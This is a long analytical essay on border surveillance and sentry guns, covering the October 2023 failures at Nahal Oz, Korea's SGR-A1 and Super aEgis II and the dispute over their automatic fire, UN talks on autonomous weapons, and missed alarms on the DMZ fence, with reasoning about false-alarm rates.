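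At Yiftach, colleagues told a 23-year-old observer, Isabella Sanger, that all five guns were out of action. She knew the old system well and tried it anyway. In Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*, she said she found one camera still working, fired a test round and got permission to shoot at attackers trying to escape. She missed, and they took cover behind barriers. Another observer told her to wait until they moved into a clear line of fire, so Sanger aimed at the point where they would reach the fence and killed them when they got there.

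Her account shows how much of the work still depended on the people in the room. Someone had wrongly judged a working gun unusable, and an operator had to question that. Unlike Smart Shooter's software, the gun also didn't calculate where the targets would be, or at least not well enough to keep her from missing, so two observers worked it out between them.

The loss of communications may have been more serious. Dany Tirza, who once ran the army's fence administration and later promoted facial recognition in Hebron, told PBS that the whole area depended on one control system and that the attackers cut it. Helicopters arrived, he said, but couldn't fire because nobody on the ground could tell the crews which people were Israeli soldiers.

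### How many soldiers stood behind the guns

Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers that morning, about half its weekday strength. Only 81 were fighters, and only 91 carried weapons. One sentry guarded the base, and the standby unit meant to defend it was a platoon commander and three soldiers. Machine guns were locked in storage, and nobody had told the tank crews to be ready. Ynet reports that the inquiry counted about 250 attackers inside at the peak. The news agency JNS gives 215 for the force that led the assault. The other base, where observers had reported the ten breaches, housed 33 armed soldiers.

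The attackers killed 53 soldiers at Nahal Oz, including 16 observers, and kidnapped seven more observers. Most of the observers had no weapons, because the army expected infantry to protect them. Some of those Rotlevy and colleagues interviewed still thought it was sensible not to arm them. One said that a rifle would make an observer with little training a target for anyone who wanted to take it.

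Remote control had moved the operator only several hundred metres from the fence. This protected her from a sniper watching the tower, but much less from fighters who could reach the base in minutes. The army had prepared the command post for rockets and mortars but not for an assault. The first outside reinforcements reached Nahal Oz at 13:30, about seven hours after the first report.

### Failed equipment or missing soldiers

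One explanation for the collapse is that the equipment failed. Three of the seven observation balloons on the border were already out of service, and Horowitz said operators had complained about the balloons' poor pictures for as long as she had served. The attackers then disabled some of the guns and cut communications. If the guns and communications had kept working, operators could have killed more of the attackers near the fence and commanders could have sent help to the right places.

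The alternative is that commanders had left too few soldiers behind the fence and had disregarded signs of an attack. The evidence for the shortage is strong because it comes from the army's own count. According to the Nahal Oz inquiry, the army also had signs of a threat during the night but didn't pass them to the battalions on the border, to protect its intelligence sources. Snipers had reinforced the border on Friday but pulled back that afternoon because it was unusually quiet.

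The Nahal Oz inquiry did not examine how commanders had responded to the observers' warnings, so most of the evidence about the warnings comes from other sources. Rotlevy and colleagues found that some had not been taken seriously or correctly understood. They also cite a journalist's report that a senior commander had told an observer to stop raising the alarm about unusual events across the fence or face punishment. Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department in Israeli military intelligence, told PBS that senior officers had known about Hamas's plans but assumed the plans were only training or theory.

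The inquiries have other gaps. The Yiftach inquiry took no testimony from the observers there. Ynet's *Can you guarantee it won't happen again?* reported that the police and the Israel Security Agency did not cooperate with the army's investigators, many of whom were also commanding troops in combat. In March 2025 a new chief of staff appointed experts to assess the quality of the earlier inquiries, according to The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7*.

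On this evidence, the shortage of soldiers and the ignored warning signs explain more of what happened at Nahal Oz than the broken equipment. The observers reported the attack at 06:31, 37 minutes before the attackers broke through the base's defences at 07:08. Ashkenazi had hoped to gain this kind of time from live pictures, but the base didn't have enough soldiers ready to use it. Even if every gun had worked, a few operators asking for clearance would have faced hundreds of people coming through many breaches at once.

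The army had not designed or rehearsed the system for that. One officer told Rotlevy and colleagues that drills prepared the observers for 12 to 15 attackers at a single point, and that drills with several raids staged them one after another. Tirza said the fence was built to stop "one, two, three terrorists", and that it takes an army to stop an army.

More soldiers might not have been enough either. Nahal Oz might have had around 160 fighters at weekday strength, still fewer than the attackers, and nobody had trained them to defend the base itself. An earlier warning would probably have helped more, because commanders could have woken the soldiers, manned the positions and prepared the tanks before the guns and communications failed.

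Many soldiers were away from Nahal Oz that Saturday because they were on weekend leave, according to the inquiry into the attack there. Since about 2020 the General Staff had let units send about half their fighters home at weekends, because soldiers wanted the leave and commanders assumed that an attack would come on a weekday. Trust in the guns may still explain why the army thinned its troops along the border as a whole, since it bought the guns partly to replace exposed patrols.

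## The SGR-A1 sentry gun: detection, challenge and the decision to fire

The guns on the Gaza fence fire when an operator presses a button. South Korea's SGR-A1 is reputed to need no operator, but its maker denies this. Its designers also gave it a loudspeaker and a microphone so that it can challenge strangers for a password.

### From the 2003 budget to one guard post

The South Korean government began funding the project in 2003. Samsung Techwin and Korea University led a group of four institutions, which had prototypes by 2006. Shin Hyun-don of the defence ministry said the aim was for a robot system to take over the guard and observation work that soldiers did at the front. Crane, in *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions*, gave a projected price of about $200,000 and expected the gun to be available in late 2007.

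The SGR-A1 was still on trial in 2010, possibly because an earlier test had gone badly. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (Dunnigan, 2008) reports that a year-long test ended in autumn 2007, and that South Korea then halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the border because the sensors had failed to detect people trying to cross. Other accounts of the programme don't mention this halt, so it is uncertain, but a disappointing test would fit the dates.

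In June 2010 the army installed the gun at a guard post in the central sector. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (Agence France-Presse, 2010) describes this as a deployment, but the ministry spokesman it quotes spoke only of testing. The trial was due to run until the end of the year. According to the trade news site Army Technology, guard posts along the whole 250 km zone would get the guns if the trial succeeded. Agence France-Presse gave the cost as 400 million won ($330,000) for a unit of two robots. That is $165,000 per robot, so it may not conflict with the earlier estimate of $200,000.

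There is no public evidence that the wider deployment followed. *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep* (Parkin, 2015) called Samsung's turret "now-defunct", and SIPRI listed it as retired in 2017. But Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly in operation, and the website We Are The Mighty still described the guns as "now deployed in the DMZ" in 2021. That article quotes a Samsung spokesman from 2010, so it is poor evidence about 2021. The army most likely tried the gun in 2010 and had given it up by about 2015, though officials have never published the number of guns or the result of the trial. SIPRI says the army also tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq.

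The 2010 article in Stars and Stripes placed the robots just outside the southern boundary of the DMZ, which may settle part of the dispute over where the gun stood. If that is right, a gun could watch the zone without breaking the armistice, and the reports of a "DMZ trial" and SIPRI's conclusion would both be roughly correct.

### From a warm shape to the fire button

Samsung Techwin, the gun's maker, calls it the SGR-1 in its brochure *Samsung SGR Series*, and many news reports use the same name. The brochure is undated and aimed at buyers such as airports and power plants, so the army's version of the gun may have differed.

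One part of the SGR-A1 only searches, using a low-light camera and a heat camera. According to a 2008 account by American philosophers and an engineer, the gun could pick out a person by starlight. When something moves, pattern-recognition software distinguishes people from animals and other objects, according to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007). A second part, with its own camera, a lamp and a laser rangefinder, then follows the person while the first keeps searching.

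An operator can choose whom to follow, or the software can pick from a ranked list of targets. If three people are crossing, the software may therefore select which one the gun points at before anyone has looked at the screen.

The machine also sends an alert to a command centre. Accounts differ on what happens next. In one version, the machine itself demands a password through the loudspeaker and uses voice recognition to check the answer. If the person doesn't give the right code within a short time, the machine's alarm, rubber bullets or live fire may follow. In the other version, which SIPRI gives, the alert comes first, and an operator then uses the gun's camera and loudspeaker to warn the person and decides whether to shoot. However, SIPRI's statement covers both the SGR-A1 and the Israeli Sentry Tech, and the article it cites is about the Gaza border.

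Both accounts of the gun could be true. The voice recognition may have been a feature of the 2006 prototype that the army chose not to rely on, or it may have handled the first challenge before an operator took over.

The operator had several ways to use force. The brochure lists spotlights and an acoustic device that can carry a spoken warning or a very loud alarm. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* says the alarm could make intruders nauseous enough to drop to the ground. The gun could fire real or rubber bullets. Army Technology mentions a machine gun and a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher.

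None of these captures anyone. In the brochure, the operator provides "suppression", meaning fire or noise that pins the intruder down, while "strike teams" are on their way. Samsung sold the system as a way to use fewer soldiers and to send them to the right place instead of relying on patrols. The weapon was optional. Without it, the system could still spot people and call soldiers, which was most of what it did. SIPRI makes a similar point about all three sentry guns it studied, and suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name.

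### What the quoted ranges measure

Descriptions of the SGR-A1 give several distances, and it is not always clear what they refer to. Computerworld, for example, reported that the gun could both spot and shoot someone from more than two miles (3.2 km) away, which is more than four times the shooting range Velez-Green gives.

| Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4 km by day, 2 km at night | How far away the cameras can detect someone, according to the usual specification |
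| 3.2 km by day, 1.6 km at night | The same thing in Velez-Green's account |
| About 1 km by day, 500 m at night | Where the picture becomes good enough to tell a person from a deer (estimate) |
| 800 m | How far the machine gun can engage someone |
| About 100 m | How far away a microphone can pick up a shouted answer (estimate) |

The first estimate uses a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s that recognising what kind of thing an object is takes about four times as much detail as detecting it. A camera that can just detect a man at 4 km should therefore recognise him as a man at about 1 km. Software that also analyses his movement might recognise him from further away.

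The gun's loudspeaker can reach much further than a person's shouted reply. A shout measures about 88 decibels one metre from the mouth and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. At 100 m it is down to 48 decibels, roughly the level of quiet conversation. At 800 m it is about 30 decibels, as faint as a whisper, and a light wind in the trees would drown it out. A man at the limit of the gun's range could hear the demand for a password and shout the correct one without the machine picking it up.

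The ranges also show how much time an operator has. On Velez-Green's figures, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second in daylight takes about 29 minutes to get from the edge of the cameras' view, at 3,200 m, to the edge of the gun's range, at 800 m. At night he takes between nine and ten minutes. If he runs at 4 metres per second, those times fall to ten minutes by day and a little over three at night. That is enough time for a person to look at a screen and decide. In hilly or wooded country, though, someone may first come into view 200 m away, which leaves the operator very little time.

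### A password in place of a name

The SGR-A1's software distinguishes people from everything else, and its password challenge separates those who know the password from those who don't. Neither is meant to identify individuals, unlike the software at a Hebron turnstile.

The presumption that anyone in the DMZ is an enemy also appears in a report on the ethics of military robots by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), which California Polytechnic State University produced for the US Office of Naval Research. They concluded that the gun does not have to tell friend from foe. But Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, listed equipment for exchanging army codes among the gun's features, which would be unnecessary if everyone were always treated as an enemy. Its designers evidently expected some of the people in front of it to be South Korean soldiers. The rule was probably that everyone counted as hostile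 until they gave the code.

The SGR-A1 puts the burden of identification on the person in front of the gun. According to Army Technology, the operator on the Korean border could order the gun to fire if he failed to identify the threat over the audio or video link. Not knowing who someone was could become a reason to shoot, though an officer may well have required more than that. In Hebron, by contrast, a soldier whose screen showed "unknown" was supposed to phone an office and ask.

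A password check can admit an infiltrator who has overheard the password, or reject a friendly soldier whose answer the software mishears. Asking again may not help much, because wind that drowns out the first answer will probably drown out the third, and a soldier with a wounded jaw will be no clearer the next time. If the software misheard one correct answer in 20 and asked three times, independent errors would lead it to reject a friendly soldier only once in 8,000 challenges (20 × 20 × 20). Because the errors are probably not independent, the rate could be close to one in 20 in bad conditions.

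### A defector, a surrendering soldier and a lost patrol

Suppose a North Korean conscript leaves his post at two in the morning and walks south. The heat camera detects him, the software classes him as a person, and the system demands a password he can't know over its loudspeaker. He understands the words, since both sides speak Korean, and his best chance is to stop and raise his arms. But his own side may also have heard the loudspeaker and learned where he is. If they start shooting and he runs towards the South Korean post to escape, he moves just as an attacker would. An operator who hears shots behind him may guess that he is fleeing, but software that works only from heat, movement and a missing password can't work that out.

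The designers planned for surrender. According to Velez-Green, the gun can recognise a dropped weapon as well as raised arms. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph, taken no later than 2007, of the robot being tested with a soldier playing a surrendering enemy, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the software recognises surrender correctly. A soldier who has a broken arm or is carrying a wounded friend won't raise both hands, and a man about to throw a grenade also lifts an arm. A rifle that has been lying on cold ground may hardly show up on a heat camera, so the software could struggle to confirm that a soldier has dropped it.

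Recognising a surrender protects the surrendering soldier only if it stops the gun from firing. None of the published descriptions explains whether the software blocked the trigger when it detected raised hands or only alerted the operator. The difference is small when an operator controls the gun, because he can see the hands himself, but if the gun fired on its own, the soldier's life would depend on the software blocking the trigger.

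A lost South Korean patrol would normally know the password, but armies change passwords often, and a patrol that has been out in a snowstorm since the previous day may have only the old one. The software treats yesterday's password as wrong. An operator would probably recognise it and become curious. He could ask the men for their unit and their commander's name, then phone to find out whether anyone was missing.

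In all three cases the operator helps by using something outside the procedure, such as the sound of shots or a phone call. If his orders were to fire at anyone who failed the challenge, he would add little, and the defector and the patrol would be in almost as much danger as from an automatic gun.

### Where the claim about automatic fire comes from

According to Gibson, Samsung Techwin openly advertised at the gun's launch in 2006 that it could detect, question and fire on an intruder without a human operator. He called South Korea's later position a "rhetorical U-turn".

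Myung Ho Yoo, who had led Samsung's team, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for Kumagai's March 2007 article that the final decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". The same year, the company insisted to Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button.

Lin and colleagues gave the most quotable version of the claim the following year, writing that either a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". They cited no source for this, and nothing in their report, a survey of ethics and risk, suggests that they tested or examined the gun. They may have relied on the 2006 publicity or on the IEEE Spectrum article.

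In July 2010 a company spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, told Stars and Stripes that the robots had automatic surveillance but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Three years later, according to TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, the company still maintained that a human in a remote bunker must make the decision to fire, but experts suggested that an operator could hack the robot to make lethal decisions itself.

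Velez-Green accepted the claim as probable, citing Yoo's remark, the California report, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, and news outlets including The Atlantic, the BBC, NBC and The Verge. A 2020 factsheet by the peace campaign Korea Peace Now has a reference list that overlaps heavily with his and links to the California report, IEEE Spectrum, The Atlantic, the BBC and The Verge. These long lists make the claim look better supported than it is. None of the writers is known to have seen the gun fire by itself or to have had access to its software, so the later reports probably repeat the earlier ones.

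Human Rights Watch is an exception in calling the Korean gun a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon. Its caption to the 2007 photograph also said the robot could fire if a human granted the command. The organization campaigns against autonomous weapons, so it had reason to present the gun as one.

### Testing the inference from Yoo's remark

Velez-Green reasoned that if Yoo thought a human should make the decision, the robot must have been able to make it. This inference is weak because people say "should" about rules they have already built into a system as well as rules they hope others will follow. Yoo may have been explaining why his team made the gun wait for a person.

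His words suggest that the question had come up and that he thought a robot could, in principle, make the decision. They are only weak evidence that the gun could fire by itself, because an engineer might well have said the same thing whether or not it could. If the designer of a gun that could fire by itself would make such a remark 70% of the time, and the designer of one that couldn't would make it 60% of the time, a reader who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the gun could fire by itself at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or 54%.

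Velez-Green noted that Samsung had a motive to deny that the gun had an automatic mode, because reports of killer robots on the border had already brought South Korea bad press. That makes the denial less convincing, but it isn't evidence that the mode existed, since a company whose gun had no such mode would also have denied having one.

The advertising Gibson described would be better evidence, because Samsung knew what its product could do and was not yet under pressure to deny it. But Gibson wrote four years later and summarised the publicity without quoting it. Arms companies also exaggerate, and a 2006 prototype may have had features that Samsung removed before the 2010 trial.

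### Capability, mode and practice

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a gun has everything it needs to fire by itself, that it has a setting that lets it do so, and that soldiers use that setting.

| Claim | Evidence for automatic fire | Evidence for a human decision | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun had the parts to fire alone | The 2006 publicity that Gibson described, and the computer's control of tracking and aiming | The key that Samsung described | Yes, unless the key physically cut off the trigger |
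| It had a setting for automatic fire | Lin and colleagues | Samsung's denial, and a brochure that describes only remote operation | Unknown |
| Soldiers let it fire alone | None | Reports of the 2010 trial, in which operators gave the order | No |

The key matters most for the first claim. If turning it closed the electrical circuit to the trigger, no software could have fired the gun until somebody turned it. If turning it only sent a signal to the computer, a programmer could have changed how the computer responded, which is roughly what the experts in TribLive's report had in mind. Popular Science's account, as Velez-Green relays it, doesn't make clear which kind of key it was.

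Whether or not the SGR-A1 had an automatic firing mode, adding one to a remotely fired gun was a small step. The machine already detected people, tracked them and aimed at them, and its trigger must have been electrically operated for a remote operator to fire it. Automatic fire only required linking the trigger to the detection system, so that the gun fired when a detected person gave no password. The army's procedures would have mattered more than the engineering. According to SIPRI, in 2010 they called for at least two people per gun, an operator and a commander.

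There is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anyone, in any mode.

### The Super aEgis II and its cautious buyers

DoDAAM has been much more open than Samsung about what its gun can do. The Super aEgis II, whose development was completed in 2010, fires heavier 12.7 mm ammunition and can supposedly detect and lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night.

The password that unlocks the machine was meant to calm fears that it would engage without warning, according to Asian Scientist's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017). With the SGR-A1, by contrast, the stranger in front of the gun had to say a password to avoid being treated as an enemy.

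The Super aEgis II kept its fully automatic mode alongside the two supervised ones, so only the way it is used keeps it from firing automatically. DoDAAM, as the seller, has an interest in seeming responsible, but its statement that all its customers kept a person in the loop is believable because those customers had asked for the safeguards themselves.

Their caution makes sense given where they put the guns. SIPRI reports exports to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns protect air bases and other important sites. Mechanics, cleaners and delivery drivers come and go at an air base, so nobody could assume that everyone in view was an enemy. Parkin makes the same point about any place where friend and foe might mix. DoDAAM was reportedly working on software to tell them apart by their uniforms, but that would not protect a cleaner without a uniform, and an attacker could wear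 a stolen one.

It is uncertain whether the Super aEgis II also guards the Korean border. Parkin reports only tests at the DMZ. StrategyPage (2020) wrote that one stood in a concrete tower there and was faulty when North and South Korean troops exchanged fire that year. It added that the gun could fire automatically at people sneaking across but that operators more often fired it remotely. "More often" implies that it sometimes fired by itself, which would contradict DoDAAM. StrategyPage gives no example, and its account also conflicts with SIPRI's statement that South Korea has never fielded these guns in the DMZ. This is too little evidence to conclude that anyone has used the automatic mode.

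DoDAAM's gun shows that a South Korean firm could build an automatic mode within a few years of Samsung's first prototypes. This makes the claim about the SGR-A1 more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### The case for letting a gun fire by itself

Velez-Green argued that automatic fire on this border would make war less likely. An operator who has to approve each shot can lose track when many people attack at once or in several places, and a sniper may escape before the operator approves the shot. Velez-Green thought North Korea would be less inclined to attack if it expected its soldiers to face guns that could fire without approval.

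His point about numbers is serious, as the October 2023 attack on the Gaza fence showed. The sniper is a less convincing example, because a man lying still behind cover is about the hardest target for a machine that detects warm, moving shapes.

The argument about deterrence has a gap, because a capability deters only people who believe it exists, and Samsung was publicly denying that this one did. North Korea might have disbelieved the denial, as Velez-Green did, but then the rumour would have been the deterrent, and South Korea could have benefited from it without ever switching the mode on.

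Mistakes could also start the kind of fight the gun was supposed to prevent. Suppose a camera sees 200 deer and wild boar a night and the software mistakes 1% of them for people. An operator would check the screen twice unnecessarily. An automatic gun would fire two bursts a night because the animals couldn't give a password, and North Korean soldiers who heard the shots wouldn't know what had caused them. In the 2020 exchange, according to StrategyPage, inexperienced North Korean troops fired a machine gun by accident, and the South answered with about 30 rounds before both sides stopped. Nobody was hurt, but the risk would grow if accidental fire became frequent.

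Velez-Green accepted that automatic guns need an off switch, either a remote signal or a control on the gun itself. He conceded that an operator would probably be too late to save the first innocent people the gun fired at, and could only prevent more deaths. The switch would therefore probably not save a defector walking alone.

### Whether any rule requires a person to fire

No treaty requires a human to decide each shot. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and on people who have clearly surrendered, and it requires commanders to take precautions against hitting them. These duties fall on the people who set up a gun and switch it on, even if it fires automatically. Lawyers still disagree about whether those people could meet their duties using such a gun.

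South Korea has been discussing its own AI ethics standards. Kim's *Active Development of Defense Robots, Efforts to Establish AI Ethics Standards* describes both defence companies' research on combat robots and a continuing ethical controversy. Ethics standards can influence what companies build, but they lack the force of a treaty.

Governments have been discussing an international rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular kinds of arms. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Before the November conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

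The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The members decide by consensus, so any country can stop an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

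The effect of an accord on the Korean guns would depend heavily on its wording. A rule against using automatic fire would let DoDAAM go on selling the Super aEgis II with all three modes, and other governments would have to trust each owner to leave the automatic mode off. A rule against building that mode would be stricter, but inspectors would have to examine the software, and a programmer might be able to put the mode back after they left. A requirement for a key that physically cuts off the trigger would be the easiest to check, but an operator could turn the key at the start of a shift and leave it in unless the rule also required a person to approve each shot.

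## What happens when an alarm sounds on the Korean border

South Korea tried out the armed SGR-A1 and, as far as outsiders can tell, gave it up. The system the army installed along its front-line fence in 2015 and 2016 is unarmed. Its sensors and cameras raise an alarm, and soldiers have to work out what caused it and go and look. Outsiders know far more about how well this system works than about the gun, because after several people got past the border guards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military command, had to explain in public how it happened.

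### From the wire to the control room

The fence runs along the southern edge of the DMZ, about 2 km south of the Military Demarcation Line, the actual border. Soldiers guard the fence from a chain of general outposts. Asia Economy's *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers* lists their equipment: fibre-optic sensors along the barbed wire, cameras every few hundred metres, radar, and thermal observation devices, which show body heat in the dark.

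A fibre-optic sensor is a cable with light running through it. Pulling, bending or cutting the cable changes the light, which triggers an alert. Animals set it off as well as people, according to *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored*, a November 2020 article by Yang, who covers the military for Asia Economy. Yang wrote that the army had still not repaired equipment damaged by heavy rain that August. The Korea Times (2021) reported that an alarm also rings at the unit guarding an area when a camera there picks up a moving object.

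Soldiers watch the pictures on screens and hear the alarms. The head of the battalion's control room can report an alarm to the commander, but in one case closed an alarm without reporting it. A small team goes to the fence to check for damage or an intruder. Other soldiers maintain the equipment. The 28th Division stationed a maintenance unit at the outposts, the first such unit on the front line, according to Stars and Stripes. The division also rotates some of its reconnaissance soldiers forward so they can respond faster.

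The team may not know exactly where to look. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* gives the system's detection range as about 50 metres in the centre and west and 30 metres in the east, compared with a few metres at civilian airports. If this is the length of fence one alarm covers, as seems likely, a team in the east has 30 metres of wire to examine, often at night.

### The knock on the barracks door

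On 2 October 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed several rows of barbed wire and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks (a window, according to Asia Economy). The soldiers inside learned of his crossing from the knock. A camera at the guard post was out of order, according to The Korea Times' *Proposed border security system shows high test failure rate* (2012).

The defence minister apologised and promised to finish the new guard system early. The army planned to spend about 150 billion won ($135 million) on it. But that same week Jin Sung-joon, an opposition member of parliament, disclosed that inspectors had been testing cameras and sensors at a front-line unit for more than nine months and had found errors in the alarms and the software. Other lawmakers doubted that the equipment would work in terrain so thick with trees and bushes.

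Yang writes that all the suppliers failed the army's evaluation, and that the army then relaxed its requirements considerably because commanders wanted credit for the installation. The commanders' motive is hard to check, but Jin's disclosure supports the claim about failed tests. The system installed in 2015 and 2016 had therefore met a lower standard than the army's original one.

### A climb that set off no alarm

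At about 7 p.m. on 3 November 2020, a man in his late twenties jumped the fence near Goseong, on the east coast. Soldiers found him at about 10 the next morning, and he told them that he was a former gymnast and wanted to defect, according to KPBS's *North Korean Former Gymnast Fled To South Korea By Jumping Fence* (2020).

Thermal cameras had shown the man near the border on 2 November, according to the Miami Herald. Asia Economy's *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front* reported that soldiers watched on a thermal device as he climbed. So they recognised an intruder at once, but still took about 14 hours to catch him. Inspectors went to the division to find out why troops had set out late and why the fence sensor had not gone off.

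The Joint Chiefs presumed that a loose screw in the sensor's "upper detection trigger" had stopped the alarm from sounding. Yang adds in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* that nobody had inspected the system since its installation about five years earlier.

An official had suggested another explanation in a broadcast report, *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system*. The man, who weighed about 50 kg, might have steadied himself on a steel pillar, so that the sensors registered no major shift in weight. That would be a worse problem for the army, because tightening screws would not help the sensors detect another light, agile climber. The army believes the same man climbed the fence again in January 2022, and that time the alarm went off. This supports the screw explanation, although he may have climbed differently the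 second time.

### The swimmer at Goseong

Three months later, on 16 February 2021, a man in a diving suit came ashore in the same area after swimming for about six hours. He crossed a coastal fence, not the one along the DMZ, but the soldiers had the same job of watching screens and answering alarms. The times in the table come from the Joint Chiefs' inquiry, as reported in The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021) and Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*.

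| Time | Cameras and alarms | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 01:05 to 01:38 | Four coastal cameras film the man five times. An alarm sounds twice. | Nobody acts on either alarm. |
| 01:40 to 01:50 | No recording. | The man goes through a drain under the fence. The unit does not know the drain exists. |
| 04:12 to 04:14 | Fence cameras film him three times. No alarm sounds. | Nobody notices him. |
| 04:16 to 04:18 | Cameras at a checkpoint film him twice. | A guard sees him on the screen and reports him. |
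| 04:47 | | The alert reaches key departments and officials. |
| 07:27 | | Soldiers capture him. |

A guard recognized the intrusion on the ninth recording, three hours and 11 minutes after the first. The alert went out 31 minutes later.

Connecticut Public (2021) reported that one of the two missed alarms went off while a soldier was adjusting the computer system, and he took it for an error. The other sounded while a soldier was on a work-related phone call. The first mistake is easy to understand, since adjusting a system often does produce false alarms, but he could have taken a few seconds to check the camera picture before dismissing the alarm.

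The Joint Chiefs blamed soldiers for not following procedures and the unit for managing its drains poorly. In July 2020 a defector had returned to the North through a drain on the western side of the border, and the authorities had ordered coastal units to check the barriers in their drains by August. The inquiry found three drains that were not on the unit's list. The one the swimmer used was 90 cm wide and 26 metres long, and its barrier was probably broken before he got there.

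### Six soldiers and a clock four minutes out

On 1 January 2022 a North Korean defector crossed back into the North. At 12:51 p.m. a camera filmed him near the Civilian Control Line, which limits civilian access to the border area. Soldiers sent a warning message and did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence into the DMZ and set off an alarm, according to Shim (2022), *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*.

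This time six soldiers went to look, according to the Associated Press (2022); Shim's "six units" appears to be a mistake. They checked the fence for damage, found none and reported nothing abnormal. They missed footprints in the snow and white down from the man's coat on top of the wire, according to the blog DMZ War's *RoK Response to DMZ Crosser Revealed as Boondoogle*, which cites the newspaper Hankyoreh.

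Three cameras had recorded the defector five times. The soldiers watching the screens missed him live. The Joint Chiefs blamed blurred pictures and a crossing point behind a guard post. The soldiers then replayed the recording and missed him again, because the storage server's clock was about four minutes off and so they watched the wrong stretch of video. They had been instructed to synchronise the clocks twice a day. The head of the battalion's control room closed the matter without telling the battalion commander, according to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*.

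At 9:17 p.m., two hours and 41 minutes after the alarm, a thermal device picked the man up inside the DMZ. Now the battalion commander knew that somebody was there, but he assumed it was a North Korean coming south. By 10:49 p.m. the man was across the border. The Joint Chiefs' account puts much of the blame on the commander's misjudgment and the slow response that followed from it. (Yang has him crossing the fence at 12:51 p.m., which can't be right if the search began about three hours after the alarm, as Shim reports.)

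In this case the sensor worked as intended. A correct clock, or a team that checked the snow as well as the wire, would have helped more than better detection. Software that fetched the video automatically would have made the same error if it had relied on the same wrong time.

All four crossings took place in the sector of the 22nd Division, which guards both the land border and the coast, so they are weak evidence of how well other divisions do. News reports also cover failures more than successes. When a team quickly finds somebody at the fence, there may be no inquiry to read about, so nobody outside the army can work out what share of crossers the system catches.

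### Why operators dismiss alarms

Between February and June 2020 the Joint Chiefs measured how often the system raised false alarms. Each company outpost had one every four and a half minutes on average, or 320 a day. A bird landing on the fence or a strong wind could set one off. According to Yang, the Joint Chiefs did this study to justify buying a replacement, so they had a reason to make the old system look bad. But Asia Economy reported that defence inspectors who visited the 22nd Division's sector in 2021 also found frequent false alarms from ageing equipment.

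Checking 320 alarms a day at five minutes each would take one operator almost 27 hours, so the operator must check some of them more quickly or skip them.

The workload is only part of the problem. Suppose a much quieter sector gets ten false alarms a day and one real crossing a year. That makes 3,650 false alarms for each real one, so an operator who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 99.97% of the time. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes with the number of false ones.

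| False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real, with one crossing a year |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 116,800 | about 1 in 117,000 |
| 10 | 3,650 | about 1 in 3,650 |
| 5 | 1,825 | about 1 in 1,825 |
| 1 | 365 | about 1 in 365 |

Halving the false alarms doubles the share of alarms that are real and gives the operator twice as long to check each one. But he still gets more than 1,800 false alarms for every real one, so dismissing every alarm would still be correct almost every time. For one alarm in ten to be real, the sector could have only nine false alarms a year.

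One crossing a year is also a high estimate for a single sector. Three North Korean soldiers had crossed along the entire land border by mid-October 2012, and people thought that was a lot. Most conscripts who watch these screens will never see a real crossing during their service, so they have little chance to learn what one looks like.

Fewer false alarms would make no difference to a crossing that sets off no alarm, like the gymnast's, or to a team that looks at the fence and misses the footprints. The chance of catching someone is roughly

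d × r × f

where d is the chance that the equipment raises an alarm, r the chance that the operator then takes it seriously, and f the chance that the team then finds the person. Nobody has published these numbers. If they were 90%, 50% and 80%, the army would catch 36% of crossers. If halving the false alarms raised r from 50% to 60%, the army would catch 43%. Even an operator who took every alarm seriously would bring it only to 72%.

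Commanders can push operators to miss fewer intruders, but the operators will then raise more false alarms, and vice versa. The South Korean university UNIST explains this trade-off using wartime radar operators who had to tell enemy aircraft from birds. An operator whose superior shouts at him for missing a plane starts reporting more birds as planes. If the superior threatens him for raising false alarms, he reports fewer birds but misses more planes. On the Korean fence, a soldier who sends six others into the cold for a deer hears about it that night, whereas a missed crossing may never be noticed. After a scandal over a missed crossing, soldiers are presumably under more pressure to raise alarms for a while.

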